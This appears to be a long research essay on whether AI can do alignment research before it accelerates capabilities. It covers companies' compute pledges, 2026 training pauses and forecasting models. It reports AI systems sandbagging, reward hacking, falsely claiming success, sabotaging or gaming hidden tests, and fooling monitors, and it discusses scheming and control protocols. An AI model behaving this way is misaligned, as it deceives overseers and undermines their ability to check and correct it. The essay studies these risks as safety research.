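In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years, to align superintelligence. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected other teams to contribute.

The team got far less than 20%. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, even though it never came close to receiving the promised share. One of them said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The team published research on weak-to-strong generalisation, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that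 the team's actual share was about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI disputes that it broke the promise. It told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring the pledge. The original announcement mentioned other teams, but OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded.

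OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023, so even if kept in full, the promise would have covered a shrinking share of the company's total. If OpenAI's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimated rate for the world as a whole, the promised amount would have been about 6% of the total after one year and less than 2% after two.

This episode fits the incentive argument, but commercial pressure may not be the whole explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, one of its two leaders, voted to fire Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days. Sutskever stopped working with the team, which lost the only member with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

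### What the companies did with their pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their training in 2026, giving up valuable time. How they used that time gives some idea of which problems they consider urgent.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the reinforcement learning environments it used for its main models | About a month from April | Rebuilt the underlying software, then tested and repaired the environments |
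| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Secured its research environments and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and set stricter safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Built a system to detect and block attempts to escape |

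Most of this was security and monitoring, which can contain a misaligned model without making it better aligned. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its summer pauses gave it time for these two things. OpenAI also did some alignment work. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, for example by training models to be more honest about what they have done. OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout.

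Anthropic's freeze in April came closer to alignment research. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its environments and put them back into use only after fixing them. It admits human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automatic monitors.

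This partly fits the incentive argument, since Anthropic added training tasks faster than it could check them. But it then stopped to fix the tasks months before the July incidents became public. In February it had also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

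In early April, Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This was a large sacrifice in a competitive market, but Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to make it, because it was protecting its own systems, partly from attackers who might steal its models.

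Both companies have delayed profitable work to deal with failures they had seen or could expect soon. We can't infer much from either pause about whether they would accept the same delay for a failure that no model had yet shown signs of.

### How companies divide compute and staff

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its account of the pauses what share of its compute or its agents' time goes to alignment research. OpenAI says that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, a substantial expense, but one that pays for watching models rather than learning how to align them.

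The closest available evidence is Anthropic's record of one week in July 2026, when safety work used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Everything else used about seven times as much. The 12% covers all safety research, so alignment's share must have been smaller unless other safety work used almost nothing.

A small share of AI labour can still speed up a field substantially if the field had little labour before. If 6% of Anthropic's human researchers worked on safety and 12% of its AI labour went to them, safety would have gained about twice as much AI labour per person as the rest of the company's research. To check whether this is happening, outsiders would need to know how many people work in each field and how many hours agents spend in each, preferably over several months, since one week could be unrepresentative.

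In 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers had to move research on Astra to more secure computers before the work could resume, and OpenAI chose to have safety and alignment research moved first. Much of the other work on Astra was still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI described the whole process as very costly, but it could set the order without anyone else's approval.

### What a company can do alone

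Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, which means preventing a race in which every company cuts corners because the others do. A company can repair its environments, discard bad training or give alignment teams more chips on its own, but it can't stop a rival from getting ahead in the meantime.

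Setting aside more compute for alignment may delay capabilities research less than it seems. If a company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and alignment always gets 20%, the compute left for other work reaches any given level about ten weeks later than it would if alignment got none (log 1.25 / log 3.3 ≈ 0.19 years). The delay stays the same as long as the company can keep expanding its compute at that rate. Ten weeks would still be most of a three-month lead over the closest rival, and slower progress might bring in less money for chips. But competition is a much better excuse for refusing a year-long pause than for giving alignment only 1–2% of the compute.

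*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop developing its models if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities. Anthropic defended the change with the competition argument, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

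The argument is plausible if the careful company has little influence over the others and would lose its place at the frontier. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. The argument also doesn't explain why a company with a comfortable lead shouldn't use some of that lead to work on alignment. After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused some of its training later that year, when it judged the delay worthwhile.

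The companies also watch how investors view their rivals' caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic disclosed its own summer pauses at the end of August.

Two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive called for the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He had hoped that companies would compete to be safer, but he now thinks investing in safety isn't enough without slower capabilities progress. One of his reasons is that AI has begun to help build its own successors.

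Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

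Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Altman agreed the industry should slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to exaggerate its alignment work, but they wouldn't by themselves lead the company to assign more chips or researchers to that work.

Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them to advance alignment. Companies have so far taken only short breaks on their own, such as OpenAI's two-week pause, and Amodei doesn't expect any of them to take the longer delay he is asking for alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he turned to proposals for legislation. A law that slowed every American developer equally would remove much of the commercial disadvantage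 of spending longer on alignment, although companies would still face foreign competitors.

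## Being able to do alignment research and being trusted with it

A company could give alignment research plenty of chips and AI labour and still be unable to use much of the result. People can rely on an automated alignment researcher only if four conditions hold. It has to be able to do the research. People have to be able to get it to use that ability, which is called elicitation. It has to work in good faith, without sabotaging its results or holding back its best ideas. And people need reason to believe that its work is honest and sound.

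An AI can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might have learned enough in training to design an excellent honesty test but produce mediocre ones because nobody has found the right tools or instructions. Carlsmith points out that AI systems are usually much better at tasks that developers have worked hard to make them good at. Another AI might write excellent tests but leave a gap in each that only it knows about. An honest AI that left no gaps would be hardly more useful if people couldn't tell it apart from the one that did.

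### Why capabilities research can manage with less trust

Suppose an AI proposes 20 changes to a training algorithm, and three of them are useless. The company tries each change on small models and drops the ones that don't help, without needing to know whether they were mistakes or sabotage. It loses a little time and computing power. Even if a bad change ruins a large training run, the company can start again. Carlsmith contrasts this with a critical flaw in a safety case, the argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. A company that releases a dangerous system because of a flawed safety case may not get another attempt.

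Small error rates also add up, because every generation of AI needs a new safety judgement. If people have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system each time, they have a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five generations (1 − 0.9⁵). To keep the total below 5%, they would have to cut the chance per generation to about 1%. In capabilities research, by contrast, a 10% chance of failure in each of five large training runs means repeating about half a run on average.

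AI could reach expert level in both fields in the same month, and people might still start relying on it for capabilities research years before they relied on it for alignment research. If a company needed two more years to become confident in the AI's alignment research, and AI made capabilities research five times faster during that time, capabilities would advance as much as they would have in ten years at the old pace before the company could use the alignment work.

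An AI can do capabilities research quickly without acting in good faith, but not safely. An AI writing its successor's training code might secretly make the successor loyal to it, and benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this. A careful company would have to inspect that code about as thoroughly as it inspects alignment research, which would slow its capabilities work too. So the gap between the two fields depends partly on how careful the company is.

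### Why scheming matters more in alignment research

If an AI isn't scheming, its performance in one science gives some indication of its performance in another. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't hold for a schemer, which might deliberately do good work in one field and bad work in the other. A schemer has an obvious reason to weaken research that could expose its hidden objective or train it away. It has less reason to hold back capabilities research, which could make it more powerful, though it might do so if it expected its successor to have different goals. People would also be more likely to notice if it held back capabilities research, because the scores would stop improving.

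Sabotage is also harder to find than honest mistakes. Suppose AI researchers produce 10,000 results and people check 100 at random. If 5% of the results contain an honest mistake that the reviewers can recognise, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If a schemer has hidden a fatal flaw in a single result, the reviewers have a 1% chance of even looking at that result. Carlsmith notes that scientists built their good record of judging research without having to defend against much sabotage of this kind.

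Even reviewers who caught every flaw couldn't make a schemer hand over its best ideas. An AI that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability, might submit sound but unremarkable research, and people might conclude that it couldn't do better. If they can recognise better work, they can try to draw it out by rewarding it in training. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes experiments that suggest this depends on how strong the supervisor is. With a very weak supervisor, the share of a model's true ability that training recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics questions and from 99% to 60% on science questions. This is a problem for the parts of alignment research where human supervisors are also weak. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but could still sandbag afterwards, so training may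 fail if the model can tell it apart from real use.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* examined whether models could underperform on research without another AI noticing. The researchers secretly instructed Claude models to do worse on 16 machine-learning tasks while appearing to try. A weaker model, which the researchers considered more trustworthy, read a record of their work and rated how suspicious it looked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could sandbag effectively only after seeing an example, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need one. The weaker model missed much of the sandbagging, although the researchers thought people would have noticed it.

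These models sandbagged because the researchers told them to, so the experiment measures how well they can sandbag, not how inclined they are to do it. Both models are also long out of date. The researchers were especially worried that a model could perform like the previous generation on safety research that is hard to check, and at its full level on everything else. Nobody would notice, because the company would be getting the quality of safety research it was used to. But the model would have to do this consistently across related tasks, or people could catch it by comparing its performance on them.

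The monitor was more useful for choosing between pieces of work than for flagging individual cases of sandbagging. When it picked the least suspicious of five attempts, it chose an honest one about 1.5 to 3 times as often as a random choice would have. Training on a monitor's ratings might therefore discourage sandbagging even if the monitor misses many cases. But a model that learned to fool the monitor would get the same reward as one that worked honestly.

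Carlsmith sees three ways to get alignment research done despite the risk of scheming. The first AI systems able to do it may not be schemers. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he expected the first expert-level researchers to resemble them if they arrived soon. An AI that works on one experiment at a time may not need long-term goals. If scheming does arise by default, developers might detect it and prevent it. Failing that, they could use schemers only for research they can check very thoroughly, while making sure the schemers can't escape or manipulate anyone. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and thinks developers should use it only long enough to learn how to rule out scheming.

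### False claims of success

A model can also falsely report success without having a hidden long-term objective. How often models do this varies enormously with the test conditions. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task from Apollo Research in 29% of samples. Its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.4, did so in only 7%, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*.

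OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a much more ordinary test. OpenAI took records of its own staff using coding agents, cut each one off partway and had GPT-5.5 continue from there. A simulator stood in for outside tools, so the model couldn't affect any real system. A monitor rated the model's last turn from 0 to 4 for the severity of any misbehaviour. 0.01% of the turns reached level 3, the same as for GPT-5.4, and none reached level 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, nearly always in minor ways. For example, it was more likely to act as though existing work was its own.

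The low rate is reassuring only if the monitor is good. When OpenAI tested the monitor on 21 real records that people had rated as level 3, it gave them at least that rating 97.6% of the time. To test it on kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, OpenAI removed each category's description in turn. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as level 2 or higher, but fewer than half as level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could easily have missed a new kind of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI said it was adding stages to show reviewers unusual cases at lower levels.

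Neither test closely resembles alignment research, where there is often no test suite to reveal that a claimed success is false.

Cheating can also make it hard to know what a model can do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that when METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete, its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the cheating. METR didn't consider any of them reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so none of these figures gives the current rate, but they do show that models don't automatically become more honest about their work as they become more capable.

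### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong even if every AI researcher works in good faith. They assume that people and AI agents together produce an overall safety assessment for each new system, estimating from all the evidence how likely it is to be scheming. The estimate should be both low and calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% estimate are scheming. If the researchers know they have failed to align a system, they can hold it back, so Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures that the researchers mistake for successes.

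Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to catch than human researchers' mistakes. One reason is that developers train AI on human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Before training, they catch half of all the errors. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain, and reviewers catch only 18% of them. The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers still miss 82, compared with 100 before. Because the number they catch has fallen from 100 to 18, they could easily think the total has fallen just as sharply.

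Automated researchers may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. If an AI writes a test, another AI might therefore recognise it as a test, even though a human reviewer sees nothing wrong with it.

The quantity of research makes reviewing harder still, because reviewers may rush to keep up. Some arguments about very capable systems might depend on concepts that people can't understand. Once AI agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that tries to raise scores on it.

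### Ten studies that all say "safe"

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is individually sound. Suppose researchers initially think a new system is 50% likely to be a schemer. They then run ten studies on it, and the result of each is "safe". Assume that each study would always produce this result for an honest system and would produce it half the time for a schemer.

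If the studies are independent, a schemer would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times. Passing all ten would therefore lower the chance that the system is a schemer from 50% to about 0.1%, which most people would find very convincing.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, such as that the system can't tell when researchers are testing it. There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, in which case every study would say "safe" whether or not the system was a schemer. The probability that a schemer passes all n studies is

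q = f + (1 − f) × 0.5ⁿ

where f is the chance that the assumption is false. Since the researchers started at 50%, the chance that a system which passes is a schemer is q / (1 + q). With f = 0.2 and n = 10, that is 16.7%, more than 150 times the estimate that treats the studies as independent.

| Evidence, all of it saying "safe" | Chance that the system is a schemer |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
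| Ten studies that share an assumption with a 20% chance of being false | 16.7% |
| A hundred studies that share the same assumption | 16.7% |
| Two groups of five studies, each group with its own separate assumption, 20% likely to be false | 4.8% |
| Ten studies that share an assumption with a 2% chance of being false | 2.1% |

Automated researchers could easily produce another 90 studies, but these would hardly change the estimate. Testing the assumption or finding a method that doesn't depend on it would help much more, but someone would have to notice the assumption first.

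Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why language models behave as they do. They expect AI research to contain more hidden dependencies like this than human research, because copies of a model share weights and training. Human reviewers share biases as well. Agents from several companies might make more varied mistakes, but companies train their models on much of the same text.

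The links can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. People could ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers, which would leave fewer links to consider, but then they would have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases have a partial remedy. They map which pieces of evidence depend on which others and base their calculations on the whole map, though this accounts only for the links somebody has included.

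Capabilities researchers can also run ten small experiments that share a false assumption, but a large training run will usually expose it.

### Judging the process as well as the work

One reply is that people can examine whatever produced a piece of AI research as well as the research itself. Carlsmith calls the first process-focused evaluation and the second output-focused evaluation. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little.

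Companies already audit their models in this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. But an audit that caught each saboteur only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and a schemer would try to hide it.

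People can also study how a model's behaviour generalises from work they can check to work they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well on even harder problems. A more ambitious version would train an AI to imitate one trusted researcher so faithfully that people could trust it wherever they would trust her. Nobody knows whether this would work, but researchers could test it experimentally. None of these tests would be reliable for a schemer, which could behave well on everything it expects people to check.

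Interpretability might help with schemers. If researchers could see from a model's internals that it was trying its hardest to do good research, they would have much less reason to fear sabotage, even in work they couldn't follow. But ten studies done in good faith could still share a false assumption. Process-focused evaluation therefore addresses scheming better than it addresses the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, unless it also shows how good the AI's judgement is.

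### AI research that people still check

People could also keep checking the research while AI does most of the work. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* illustrates how difficult this already is. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on an alignment task for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings, which a hidden test scored. The team sometimes copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to do.

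In the first run, the scores rose steadily and the human researcher reported that it had gone well. The copied conversations showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the practice test and was optimising directly for the hidden one. A third had decided the scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries to try for a lucky score.

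The researchers also erred in the other direction. In the most open-ended task, agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post, which an AI judge scored. The researchers dismissed one run as worthless because the agents kept resubmitting the same work to get a better score. But one agent, which had restarted with no memory of the contest, had collected real data. It went back to chasing the score after it lost first place.

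In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The scoring failed, and they reached the top score almost immediately. They then devised their own harder tests and found a method that worked. Their descriptions of this work gradually became almost impossible to understand, so even in this run the team struggled to verify what the agents had done.

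A model's answers about its intentions are weak evidence because it can lie, and one reader argued that the record of its submissions was a better guide. Another suggested that each agent submit written instructions instead of a finished solution, and be scored on the result a separate agent gets by following them. Instructions that work for another agent are more likely to make sense to a person, but they could also spread a mistake that neither agent notices.

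Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing how much people have to read by having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Developers could score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could then examine each study closely. If all the original research depended on a false assumption, the best summary of it probably would too, but people would have a better chance of noticing the assumption in a few studies than in thousands.

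Each of these methods takes human time, which limits how fast alignment research can go. The delay depends on how often people have to stop the work. If they read along and intervene only when they see a problem, the delay may be small, but oversight then depends on their ability to spot problems.

### Handing over completely

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to keeping automated alignment research sound and safe. An alignment MVP doesn't require a hand-off, because AI could match or exceed the best human researchers while its safety still depended partly on human supervision. A hand-off requires much more trust, so it would probably come later.

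In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025), the safety researcher Joshua Clymer argues that people should concentrate on safely replacing themselves with AI researchers and leave those researchers to align superintelligence. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that has mistaken views about AI and whose judges always award prizes to essays that reassure them. An AI trained on those judges' decisions would learn to write reassuring essays.

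Clymer replied that the process could go in small steps. An AI that faithfully simulated three months of an expert's work could help build and check one that simulated six months, and so on up to decades. Each AI would differ only slightly from the last, so the main danger would be an AI that faked good behaviour. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer accepted that it might be dangerous by default and said that preventing this was most of the work left for people. Another commenter objected that several copies working for three months can't always do what one researcher does in six, because some steps have to follow others.

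Clymer then said he didn't expect developers to use this method. He expected them to train AI mostly on tasks whose answers they could check, and to add a little scalable oversight at the end. That leaves Yudkowsky's question open, because nobody knows whether skill and honesty on checkable tasks carry over to alignment arguments.

The commenters also disagreed about what to do after catching a model scheming. One thought that training it to stop would mostly make it better at hiding. Another proposed discarding the model, training a new one by a different method and using the scheming detector only as a final check. Suppose half of all new models are schemers, and the detector catches 90% of schemers and never flags an honest model. If developers discard every model that fails and train a new one, the first to pass has a 9% chance of being a schemer. If they instead train each failing model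 until it passes, and the training teaches only concealment, the chance stays at 50%. Discarding is better, but if developers keep adjusting their methods until a model passes, they may eventually find a method that produces schemers the detector misses.

Full hand-over would require more than ruling out scheming. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that the AI would also need good judgement on confusing questions where nobody can check its answers, including when to slow down and how to deal with rival developers. It could start out imperfect if it was good enough to make its successors more trustworthy than itself. Redwood suggests handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to supervise.

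People could also hand over one task at a time. For example, they might let AI run and interpret experiments without supervision while they still decided whether to build the next system. Redwood expects this kind of partial hand-over to matter well before a full one. In its essay, Redwood tentatively estimates a better than 90% chance that AI systems that start out trustworthy enough would manage the risks from there with only about a month's lead over other dangers. That estimate excludes the chance that people misjudge whether the systems are trustworthy enough to begin with.

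## Combining the arguments into a forecast

Making a forecast means deciding how much weight to give the arguments for each order. Jan Wehner tried this in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post from January 2026. He asked in what order AI would speed up ten areas of research tenfold, so that a year brings as much progress as ten years did before. He expects most areas of capabilities research to reach that speedup before safety research does. He spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take his conclusions lightly, but his appears to be the only attempt to score both fields on the same scale.

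### Seven factors and ten areas

Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating always means AI can speed up the area more easily, so an area scores well on compute if it needs labour more than chips. He then weighted each factor by how important he thought it was. This table uses his weights and ratings, but the averages and the last column are not his.

| Factor | Weight | Capabilities average | Safety average | Effect on capabilities' lead |
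|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.57 | 5.52 | +0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 7.09 | 4.94 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 6.80 | 3.25 | +0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 7.50 | 3.43 | +1.18 |
| Needs labour more than compute | 2.5 | 4.45 | 8.07 | −1.05 |
| Little danger from scheming | 0.4 | 8.60 | 1.20 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive | 0.5 | 9.13 | 3.95 | +0.30 |

To rate the areas, Wehner skimmed some papers from each and read AI-written reports about the daily work. For available data, he also checked how many papers Google Scholar listed, and for insight, he had a small Claude model rate ten papers per area. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and averaged them with his, giving his a weight of five-eighths. The models' ratings are a weak check on his, since he had already read reports by similar models.

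An area's final score is the weighted average of its seven ratings. The weights add up to 8.6, so the score for improving pre-training algorithms is

(1.0 × 3.12 + 1.5 × 6.12 + 0.2 × 7.75 + 2.5 × 7.50 + 2.5 × 2.12 + 0.4 × 9.00 + 0.5 × 9.38) / 8.6 = 5.37

Pre-training has clear feedback and a strong commercial incentive, but its very low compute rating (2.12) puts it below three safety areas.

| Area | Field | Score |
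|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and memory) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (getting safe work from an AI that may be scheming) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
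| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. These scores have no unit, so a lead of 1.24 can't be turned into a number of years or a probability.

Small differences in the table mean very little. If pre-training's final compute rating had been one point higher, its score would have been 5.66, above interpretability's.

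The safety average also overstates the score for alignment research. The two safety areas with the highest scores, dangerous-capability tests and AI control, mostly help people measure or contain AI systems rather than align them. The other three average only 4.78. For alignment in particular, Wehner's ratings therefore favour capabilities more than his headline result does.

### Changing the weights

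Wehner warns that his conclusions are sensitive to the weights. The recalculations below use his published ratings but are not his own.

| Change to the model | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 5.21 |
| No weight on scheming | 6.34 | 5.40 |
| Equal weight on all seven factors | 7.02 | 4.34 |
| No weight on feedback | 6.02 | 5.94 |
| Weight of 6 on compute | 5.87 | 6.04 |

If feedback is left out of the weighting, the two fields nearly tie. With the other weights fixed, safety moves ahead once the weight on compute rises from 2.5 to above about 5.4, which is almost half of the total weight. Moving 1.4 points of weight from feedback to compute is also enough to put safety ahead.

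Changing the weight of any other single factor couldn't do this, because compute is the only factor on which safety has the higher average. So the forecast depends mainly on how much it matters that capabilities results are easier to check and that capabilities research needs more chips.

There is little evidence to settle the second judgement. Compute should get more weight the harder it is to replace with extra labour, but Whitfill and Wu's two ways of measuring this gave opposite answers. Experiments in which AI agents do research support a high weight on feedback, since the agents have done far better on problems with an automatic score. But they did so in alignment as well as capabilities research, which suggests that some alignment areas deserve a higher feedback rating than Wehner gave them.

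Adding the ratings may be a mistake. Alignment theory gets nearly three-quarters of its final score from its maximum rating of 10 for compute, but having enough chips doesn't help a field if the AI can't do its research. Multiplying the ratings in a weighted geometric mean could account for this, because a high rating on one factor couldn't fully offset a very low rating on another. This would increase capabilities' lead over safety, with averages of 6.16 and 4.60, and lower alignment theory's score to 2.67.

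### What readers objected to

One commenter thought Wehner should have treated scheming as two separate cases. If AI systems don't scheme, alignment could be automated at about the same time as capabilities research, but if they do scheme, capabilities would probably come first. Wehner agreed that a better model would separate the two cases. He had halved the weight on scheming because he didn't know whether it would be a problem, and he pointed out that capabilities would still lead without it.

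The same commenter argued that capabilities research will become harder to measure as AI improves. When models can do most week-long tasks, developers will need even longer tasks to tell whether a new model is better, so each test will be slow. They will have to speed up these tests or find a faster substitute. Pre-training already has one, prediction error, and efficiency research doesn't need one because it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Alignment researchers could never safely run the most direct test, so they already rely on substitutes, many of which are quick.

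If this is right, the feedback ratings for post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding are too high. Lowering all three to the safety average of 3.43 would halve capabilities' lead, from 1.24 to 0.62, but would not change the order.

Another reader noted that Wehner assumes capabilities research needs less creativity than alignment research. This may be true of improving today's language models, but it was less true of the research that produced the transformer, the network design those models use. Wehner accepted that his forecast would be much less relevant if very capable AI came from a different approach.

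A commenter who works on data generation suggested an eighth factor, whether a large amount of mediocre work is useful. A thousand examples of an AI planting a security hole can help control researchers even if none would fool an expert, whereas a thousand mediocre ideas for pre-training may be of very little use. Wehner liked the suggestion and thought this factor would favour control, dangerous-capability tests and data generation. He also noticed that it overlaps with feedback, because people can tolerate many bad attempts only if they can easily find the good ones.

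The existing factors have this overlap problem too. Long tasks give slow feedback, so a field can lose points twice for the same difficulty. And if companies have a strong incentive to automate an area, they will build better tests and collect more data for it. So the weights can't be read as the importance of seven independent factors.

Wehner himself raises a more basic objection, that a general advance in AI could speed up all ten areas almost at once, which would make their ranking matter much less. He also leaves out how easily researchers can divide up the work, where people slow it down, what happens when AI does only part of it, and whether researchers move to other areas as their own is automated.

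### A second ranking of safety research

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a later post by someone moving into safety research, scores fields out of 5 on only two factors, feedback and economic incentive. It doesn't include capabilities research, and it concerns AI running the whole research process with few or no people, which is a higher threshold than a tenfold speed-up.

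Scalable oversight comes first in this ranking, followed by interpretability and AI control. Theoretical alignment and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason) come last. Interpretability has a higher total than scalable oversight, 9 points to 8, but the writer put oversight first because automating the other fields depends on it. The writer admitted that this argument may be circular, since automating oversight research would itself require good oversight.

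The two rankings have five areas roughly in common. Wehner orders them as tests, control, interpretability, oversight and theory. The later post also puts theory last but reverses the order of the other four, so the rank correlation between the two lists is zero.

Wehner and the later post disagree partly because they consider different factors. Wehner scores dangerous-capability tests highly in large part because their tasks are short and need little compute, which the later post doesn't consider. The later post also covers tests of alignment, which its writer considers harder to validate than tests of capability. But the two also score the same factor differently. The later post gives interpretability full marks for feedback, because researchers can alter a feature inside a model and see whether its output changes as expected, while Wehner gives it 3.88 out of 10. Full marks seem too generous,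 because steering a model successfully shows that a feature affects its behaviour but doesn't show that researchers have found everything that matters.

A commenter expected all the safety fields to be automated at the same time. He thought models already have enough specialist knowledge but lack a general ability to explore open questions, which every field needs. The writer replied that this ability is made up of separate skills, and that models will learn some of them, such as implementing and reviewing experiments, before others, so fields that rely more on those skills would be automated first.

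### Pipelines and open-ended research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation that Wehner's model combines. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have already designed. In research automation, AI comes up with new ideas and tests them.

Red teaming shows how a pipeline could develop. At first, one model attacks another by following a simple procedure. Developers then give the attacking model more of what human experts know. Later, thousands of agents attack the target continuously and learn its weaknesses, while people still design the agents' methods. Eventually the agents invent new kinds of attack themselves.

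Hobbhahn describes stages of research automation that depend on how long AI can work alone. In the first stage, systems work on well-defined half-hour projects, and their own ideas are mostly useless. By the last stage, they can spend months on a vaguely defined project and have ideas as good as a top researcher's.

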